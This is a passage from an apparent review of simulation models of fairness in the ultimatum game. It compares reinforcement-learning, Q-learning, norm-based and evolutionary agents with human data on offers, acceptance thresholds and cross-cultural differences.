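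These results depend on starting the simulations with human behaviour. The rule can explain why high offers last and why small initial differences between countries grow, but not why people make high offers in the first round. With random starting propensities, the most common offer after 100,000 rounds ranged from 1 to 8 and was usually between 2 and 6.

Roth and Erev also tried a version in which agents sometimes use neighbouring strategies and slowly forget old payoffs. Offers eventually fell to the minimum in all five simulations that ran for a million rounds. But over the first hundred rounds, this version behaved much like the others, and Roth and Erev argue that this shorter period is the one to compare with people's behaviour.

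Duffy and Feltovich extended the rule so that simulated agents also add half of an observed player's payoff to the propensity of the strategy that player used. Since the agents can't see a responder's threshold, they divide this amount among all the thresholds that would have led to the same answer. The simulations predicted that observation would raise offers, as it did in the experiment.

In *Does Reasoning Enhance Learning?*, Vriend (1996) found that simple reinforcement learners ended up farther from the smallest offer when they could also reason about their experience. Vriend attributes this to an asymmetry in what they can deduce. For example, a proposer whose offer of 4 succeeds can conclude that 5 would have succeeded too, but learns nothing about 3.

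### Learning to value future offers

Roth and Erev's agents credit a strategy only with what it earned in the same round. Q-learning also counts what an action is likely to lead to later. *Decoding fairness* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies Q-learning to two agents that play each other repeatedly and take turns as proposer. An agent can offer half, a fixed lower amount *l* or a fixed higher amount, and its threshold can take the same three values.

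For each role, an agent keeps a table with an estimated value, *Q*, for every action in every situation. The situation is the combination of offer and threshold from the previous round. Most of the time the agent takes the action with the highest value, and 1 percent of the time it picks one at random. It then updates the value of that action:

new *Q* = (1 − *α*) × old *Q* + *α* × (payoff + *γ* × highest *Q* in the new situation)

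The learning rate *α* determines how quickly new results replace old experience. The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, determines how much future rewards count.

Fair offers and thresholds become common when the learning rate *α* is small and *γ* is large, for instance when *α* is 0.1 and *γ* is 0.9. The agents first abandon combinations that lead to refusals, which takes about 60,000 rounds in a typical case. Most pairs then settle on an equal split, and the rest settle on the low offer. When *α* and *γ* are both 0.1, responders accept the low offer because they give little weight to later gains. When *α* is 0.9, agents forget their experience so quickly that fair sharing becomes unstable.

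A responder who values future rewards enough can gain by refusing a low offer. Suppose the low offer is 0.3, and a single refusal leads the proposer to offer half from then on. The responder loses 0.3 now and gains 0.2 in every later round. The later gains are worth 0.2 × *γ*/(1 − *γ*) in total, which is more than 0.3 if *γ* is above 0.6. For any low offer *l* below one half, refusing is worthwhile if *γ* is above 2*l*, so a responder needs less patience to refuse a very low offer than a moderately low one.

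In the simulations, agents also share equally less often as the low offer rises. With *α* at 0.1 and *γ* at 0.9, they almost always share equally if the low offer is 0.1, about 80 percent of the time if it is 0.25, and only about half the time if it is 0.45.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that agents' pursuit of long-term rewards can explain fairness without external factors. But in their model the same two agents keep meeting, and each bases its choices on the other's last offer or threshold. A responder can therefore teach a proposer to offer more and benefit when they meet again. With random pairing in a large population, the benefit would go mostly to other responders. Zheng and colleagues also simulated 50 agents arranged in a row, which chose the fair option more than 80 percent of the time, but each agent still played with the same two neighbours and kept separate tables for each.

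The 2026 review by Zheng and colleagues describes a later model by Wu and colleagues in which agents on a grid learn whether to raise, lower or keep their current offers and thresholds. These agents shared more fairly than agents that imitated others, and fairness was again generally high when agents valued past experience and future rewards. Zheng and colleagues note that other learning rules may produce the same behaviour, and they call for experiments that test the assumptions of Q-learning directly.

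### Agents with values and norms

People may also care about fairness itself, or do what they think others expect. Mercuur and colleagues compared these possibilities with learning from one's own results. Each simulation had 16 proposers and 16 responders who kept their roles.

In one version, agents do not learn, and they differ in how much they value wealth and fairness. Proposers choose the division that best satisfies both values. Responders compare accepting the offer with refusing it, which counts as perfectly fair but earns no money.

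In another version, agents follow norms they infer from their own games. Responders accept any offer at least as high as the average they have received. Proposers offer the midpoint between the highest offer responders have refused and the lowest they have accepted.

The learning agents use a form of Roth and Erev's rule with equal starting propensities. The table compares the three types of agent with people in their first round. For the learning and value-guided agents, it shows the best-fitting parameter settings.

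| | Mean offer | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 44% | 81% |
| Agents learning from their own results | 45% | 60% |
| Agents with values | 44% | 82% |
| Agents following norms | 51% | 50% |

The close match for agents with values is limited evidence for that model, because Mercuur and colleagues adjusted two numbers, the average difference between the two values and its spread, to match two human averages. The norm-followers fail because responders refuse below-average offers, and about half of all offers are below average.

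Mercuur and colleagues also simulated ten rounds, starting the norm-following agents from human first-round behaviour. When people play ten rounds, their offers fall slightly, while acceptance drops a little and then recovers. The norm-following proposers matched the fall in offers well, but the norm-following responders' acceptance rate fell to about half. Agents guided only by values cannot reproduce any change.

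A mixture of about 10 norm-followers and 22 agents with values kept most averages within the human range. No mixture reproduced the late recovery in acceptance, although some versions of the learning agents showed similar rises and falls.

### How to tell copying from individual learning

Copying and individual learning can move average offers in the same direction, so an experiment to tell them apart has to control what each participant sees. Suppose several proposers have offered half and earned 5 dollars. Some then see another proposer offer 40 percent and earn 6 dollars, while the rest see nothing. Proposers who copy success should move toward 40 percent if they see this result, while those who learn only from their own results should behave the same whether they see it or not.

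A proposer might also lower the offer after seeing that a responder accepted 40 percent, without caring what the other proposer earned. An experimenter could separate these motives by giving some of the observed proposers a random bonus and showing only their total earnings. Participants who copy high earners would then copy the proposers who received a bonus more often than those who did not. The bonus would not affect participants who only want to know what responders accept or what others usually offer.

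Responders who have received only generous offers would be the most informative about whether people copy thresholds. They would have earned the same with a lower threshold, so their own results give them no reason to lower it. If they lowered it after seeing responders with lower thresholds earn more, that would be good evidence of copying. The experimenter would have to ask for thresholds in every round and show participants other responders' thresholds. Duffy and Feltovich's participants saw only whether other responders had accepted particular offers.

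## How well the models match human behaviour

Copying, inheritance and individual learning can all produce average offers of about 40 percent of the sum, so matching that average is an easy test. Experiments also show how people's thresholds vary, how often people refuse, how much societies differ, and when people refuse a low offer but would accept the same amount in another situation.

### Six measures

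The table compares people with four models. "Copying the wealthy" is Chen and colleagues' model, averaged over all costs of living. "Errors in learning" is Gale and colleagues' main model, starting from an even spread of strategies, with responders making errors at least as often as proposers. "Weak selection" is Rand and colleagues' model at the settings that fit best, except in the last row. "Groups" is Schank and Miller's model with a minimum interval between births.

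| | People | Copying the wealthy | Errors in learning | Weak selection | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean offer | 0.415 | 0.43 | 0.175–0.225 | 0.3–0.5 | 0.34–0.56 |
| Mean threshold | 0.271 | 0.20 | Below the offer | 0.2–0.35 | Slightly above 0.271 in the main example |
| Gap | 0.144 | 0.23 | Positive | Positive, no single figure | 0.16–0.20 |
| Rejection rate | 16% | Not reported, but zero once a run has settled | Almost zero | Not reported | Usually below 16% |
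| Shape of the threshold distribution | More between 0.25 and 0.5 than below 0.25 | One value per run | Highest at the minimum, then falling | Broad, one peak, little above 0.5 | Similar in form to the human one |
| Variation within and between populations | Wide within, moderate between | None within a settled run, moderate between runs | Varied thresholds but nearly equal offers within; outcome depends on the start | With very weak selection and rare mutation, almost none within and very wide between | Varied within; thresholds differ less between settings than between societies |

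The group model's results are close to the human figures in most rows, but Schank and Miller compare the distributions by their overall shape and give no statistical measure of fit.

Two other kinds of model are missing because no single set of figures represents them. On grids and rings, offers can reach a third of the sum or more, but thresholds are usually within 0.05 of the offers. In Akdeniz and van Veelen's commitment model, the averages depend on how often proposers know a responder's threshold, and the model does not specify this frequency.

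Averages can be misleading, as one of Schank and Miller's own simulations shows. With small groups and a mutation rate of 10 percent, the mean offer, the mean threshold and the gap between them all resembled the human figures. But the distributions of offers and thresholds both had long tails of high values that the human data lack, and responders refused offers of half or more far more often than people do (about 4 percent of the time).

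### Are high thresholds rarer than low ones?

Akdeniz and van Veelen object to models in which refusing only costs money, mainly because these models predict the wrong distribution of thresholds. In the models, errors keep producing high thresholds and selection removes those that lose the most money fastest, so zero should be the most common threshold and higher ones steadily rarer.

Gale and colleagues' equation for responders shows why. If *v* is the responders' error rate and there are 40 possible thresholds, the share of a threshold stops changing when

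share = (*v*/40) / [*v* − (1 − *v*) × (its payoff − average payoff)]

A higher payoff makes the denominator smaller and the share larger. A lower threshold never earns less than a higher one, so the shares stay level or fall as thresholds rise. Local mutation produces small ripples in the frequencies near the ends of the range, but the overall pattern is the same.

To test this prediction, Akdeniz and van Veelen pooled the answers of 2,545 responders from eight strategy-method studies and expressed each threshold as a share of the sum. Most studies asked for a single cutoff, but three asked for a separate answer to every possible offer. From these three, they kept people who always gave the same answer, people who switched once from refusing to accepting, and people who also switched back to refusing at very high offers. They used the first switch as the threshold and left out everyone else.

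Fewer thresholds were between 0 and 0.25 than between 0.25 and 0.5, inclusive of 0 and 0.5 but not of 0.25. Zero was also far from being the most common threshold.

The method may have contributed to this result, because people are more demanding when they state a rule in advance than when they answer a real offer. Some responders with stated thresholds just above 0.25 might accept less in practice. The second interval also includes exactly one half, an obvious choice for anyone who insists on equality, but a model of fair sharing should explain why people make that choice.

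The result is strong evidence against Gale and colleagues' model. It may not rule out every model in which refusing has no benefit, as Akdeniz and van Veelen conclude it does, because their argument assumes a steady supply of new thresholds and enough time for selection to sort them. Chen and colleagues' agents have no such supply and blend the strategies they copy. Few runs of that model end with thresholds near zero, even though refusing never benefits the agents. The model instead fails because all agents in a settled run have the same threshold.

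The prediction is also less certain for the model by Rand and colleagues, in which agents copy an offer and a threshold together, so a high threshold can spread because of the offer that comes with it. At intermediate selection strengths, the most common strategy in the model has a positive threshold, which is hard to reconcile with a distribution in which higher thresholds are always less common. Rand and colleagues also considered the human evidence unclear, because the few studies that had published threshold distributions disagreed. The pooled data became available about a decade later.

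Schank and Miller use the same pooled data as their target and report a similar distribution in groups, although their agents gain nothing directly by refusing. This may be possible because their agents do not all face the same offers. In a group that offers 0.4, an agent with a threshold of 0.3 accepts every offer, so the threshold does not reduce its payoff. That threshold then becomes more common in the whole population if the group happens to grow and split.

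### Selfish players who make mistakes

People might refuse low offers because they have not worked out how to earn the most money. The quantal response equilibrium formalises this idea by adding mistakes to the Nash equilibrium. The more a mistake costs players, the less often they make it. Each player's choices must also be consistent with the mistakes the others make.

Akdeniz and van Veelen apply this concept to players who care only about money. In one version, the responder decides separately about each offer and accepts an offer of *p* with probability

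e^(*λp*) / (e^(*λp*) + 1)

The number *λ* measures how well players recognise which choice earns them more. At *λ* = 0 they choose at random, and at very large values they almost never make a costly mistake. Accepting an offer of zero earns the same as refusing it, so the formula gives a one-half probability of acceptance whatever *λ* is. For any *λ* above zero, responders should accept every positive offer more than half the time.

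Akdeniz and van Veelen compared this prediction with 1,496 responses to real offers, leaving out the experiments with the highest stakes. They fitted one curve that had to pass through one half at an offer of zero, and another that did not. The second curve fitted significantly better. It is

probability of acceptance = 1 / (1 + e^(1.035 − 7.463*p*))

According to this curve, the chance that a person accepts is about 26 percent for an offer of zero, 43 percent for an offer of 10 percent of the sum, and 88 percent for an offer of 40 percent. People refuse offers below about 14 percent more often than they accept them. *Fairness in the multi-proposer-multi-responder ultimatum game* similarly reports that responders in Western samples refuse about half of the offers below 20 percent.

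Few proposers offer nothing, so the 26 percent figure depends partly on the shape of the curve. A selfish responder would also have no reason to accept an offer of zero. Frequent refusals of small positive offers are stronger evidence, because responders lose money by refusing them. In strategy-method data, where everyone answers for low offers too, responders also accept such offers less than half the time.

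If responders follow the formula, a proposer who offers *p* earns (1 − *p*) × e^(*λp*)/(e^(*λp*) + 1) on average. The most profitable offer is zero for *λ* up to 2, rises to about 22 percent of the sum when *λ* is near 6, and falls again after that. In this equilibrium the most profitable offer is also the most common one, so the most common offer among selfish players of this kind would never be half, whereas people offer half most often.

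Because people tend to refuse low offers, it is worthwhile for proposers to offer more. With the curve fitted to people's answers, the best offer is about a third of the sum. It earns the proposer an average of 0.54 of the sum, compared with 0.53 for offering 40 percent and 0.47 for an equal split. Other estimates put the best offer at 40 percent or more. Since earnings hardly change between 30 and 40 percent, small differences in the data can shift the best offer considerably.

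In a second version of the equilibrium, responders choose one threshold for all offers. The frequency of a threshold *q* is then proportional to e^(*λG*(*q*)), where *G*(*q*) is what a responder with that threshold earns on average. Raising the threshold lowers *G*(*q*), so higher thresholds should again be rarer. The pooled strategy-method data contradict this version too.

The first test also applies to many learning models in which people learn a separate response to each offer. If errors are equally likely to produce acceptance or refusal, and learning favours accepting, the acceptance rate for any positive offer should settle above one half. It can stay lower if people begin by refusing and have not yet had time to learn. This exception matters for Roth and Erev's model, which starts from people's actual first choices and aims to describe only a limited period of learning.

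### Differences within and between populations

With very weak selection and rare mutation, strategies vary too little within simulated populations and too much between them to match human behaviour. According to Schank and Miller, almost 92 percent of the mean offers in a large collection of experiments were between 0.34 and 0.57. If population averages were spread evenly from 0 to 1, only 23 percent would fall in that range.

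The small size of the simulated populations causes part of the problem. Akdeniz and van Veelen ran Rand and colleagues' model with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents, using global mutation at a rate of 0.125 and a selection strength of 1. The strategies present at one moment differed greatly from the long-run average with 100 agents but were close to it with 10,000.

A larger population removes much of the drift, but it also makes the comparison with human thresholds a stricter test of the model. In a small population, thresholds may cluster around 0.4 for a while by chance, even if zero is the most common threshold over the whole run. In a large population, an experimenter should see roughly the long-run distribution at any time. If higher thresholds are steadily less common in that distribution, it conflicts with the human data.

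### Differences between societies

Oosterbeek and colleagues found that responders' behaviour differs between regions, but found no significant regional differences in offers. Chen and colleagues therefore want a model to explain why offers vary less than rejection rates, and to produce a range of outcomes that researchers can tune to match different places.

Their own model does not meet the first requirement. A higher cost of living lowers offers but hardly changes thresholds, so a difference in living costs would mainly affect proposers' behaviour.

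Matching the range of offers across societies is too easy a test. If a model can produce offers from 25 to 55 percent, a researcher can find a setting that matches almost any society, but this doesn't explain why that society differs from its neighbour. To explain the difference, the researcher would have to measure the setting in both societies, then use it to predict their offers and thresholds. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully test their model because the experiments they used for comparison did not measure the cost of living.

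Studies of small-scale societies provide a more demanding test. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reported experiments in 15 such societies. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich, McElreath and colleagues, 2006) lets researchers compare the income-maximising offers of 15 populations. A population's income-maximising offer is the one that would earn a proposer the most, given how often people there refuse each amount. It is higher where many people refuse less than 40 percent than where nearly everyone accepts 10 percent.

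Akdeniz and van Veelen note that the income-maximising offer was high among students at Emory University and people in rural Missouri compared with the other 13 populations. Most experiments use participants from rich Western countries, so the average human threshold that modellers try to match may be higher than the average for people in general. A model with somewhat lower thresholds might describe many societies better than the usual comparison suggests.

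The cross-cultural studies also show that people's offers are related to the income-maximising offer in their own society. This relationship is more informative than any single average because changing one setting in a model may not change offers and thresholds together. Under very weak selection, the two move almost independently. In the commitment model, both rise when proposers know thresholds more often, and on grids and rings, thresholds stay just below offers. These two kinds of model therefore reproduce the relationship better, though neither predicts which societies will have high offers.

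Schank and Miller suggest that group size, birth intervals and variation in the sum could explain some of the differences between societies. Their simulated mean offers ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, almost the same range that contained 92 percent of the experimental means. But they chose their settings to explore what was possible, not to represent particular societies. Thresholds and gaps also varied less in the simulations than across societies, although responders' behaviour most needs explaining.

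A direct test would use features that researchers can observe without looking at how people play. Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (2010) studied such features in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*. Community size resembles the group size in Schank and Miller's model, but people do not necessarily share food or bargain with the same people they live among. The test would need data on how many people each person regularly shares food or bargains with and how far apart births are.

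### Why people refuse

A simulation can show how a threshold becomes common without showing why a person refuses an offer. A responder may feel angry, dislike receiving less than the proposer, or follow a rule learned in childhood. Rand and colleagues treat a preference for fairness as the immediate motive and ask how evolution or social learning could have produced it. They also mention that children object to getting less than others before they object to getting more. This suggests that refusals and generous offers have partly separate psychological causes, which fits models in which *p* and *q* can change independently.

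Research cited by Schank and Miller attributes 42 percent of the variation in responders' behaviour to genetic differences. This supports the assumption that people can inherit a tendency to refuse offers, but it does not show what advantage the tendency had or whether imitation accounts for the rest of the variation.

Blount (1995), in *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, found that responders accepted unequal offers more often when a computer generated them at random than when another participant proposed them. The responder's share was the same in both cases, so the difference in acceptance must come from how people judged the source. A simulated agent with an acceptance threshold of 0.3 doesn't make this distinction and refuses an offer of 0.2 from either source.

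*Fairness is based on quality not just quantity* reports that responders also refused offers of worse quality, such as less desirable coins, more often when the offers came from a person than from a computer. Some participants still refused the computer's offer, so intention does not explain every refusal.

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, found that people's refusals also depend on which other divisions the proposer could have chosen. This could matter because keeping 8 euros out of 10 is the more generous choice if the only alternative is to keep all 10, but the more selfish one if the only alternative is an equal split. The responder gets 2 euros either way, so an agent with a fixed threshold would give the same answer in both cases.

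*The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* (Akdeniz and Van Veelen, 2021) uses these findings to argue against the idea that refusals are a by-product of a general dislike of inequality that evolved in other situations. A further argument is that models of those other situations tend to produce altruism or spite rather than a dislike of inequality.

An agent would need several thresholds to represent these findings, such as one for offers from a computer, one for proposers who could have offered half, and one for proposers who had no fairer option. Where refusing only costs money, imitation would tend to lower all of them. With commitment, a threshold stays high only if it leads others to offer more. Proposers who know that someone refuses unfair offers may offer that person more, but a computer that chooses at random will not. The commitment model could therefore produce the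 difference Blount found if its agents could distinguish between the two sources, but existing simulations give each agent only one threshold.

Akdeniz and van Veelen conclude that the human threshold distributions do not rule out explanations based on commitment. They also favour commitment because it could explain behaviour in other games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, where neither player loses more from a mistake than the other does. This supports commitment only if people's behaviour in all these games has the same cause.

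Zhang and Fu (2018), in *Strategy intervention for the evolution of fairness*, add responders who also refuse offers of more than half, as some participants outside student populations have done. Two of the seven strategies in their model are fair. Both offer half, but one refuses only low offers and the other also refuses high ones. When Zhang and Fu added the second fair strategy, fairness became more common on average than selfishness under weak selection.

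Refusing high offers does not seem to be an advantage in itself, judging by Zhang and Fu's payoffs. If each strategy meets all seven once and the low offer is close to zero, the selfish strategy earns about 5, the fair strategy that refuses only low offers earns 5.5, and the fair strategy that refuses both low and high offers earns 5. Adding the strategy that refuses both helps the one that refuses only low offers, because they accept each other's equal splits and both refuse the selfish strategy's low offers.
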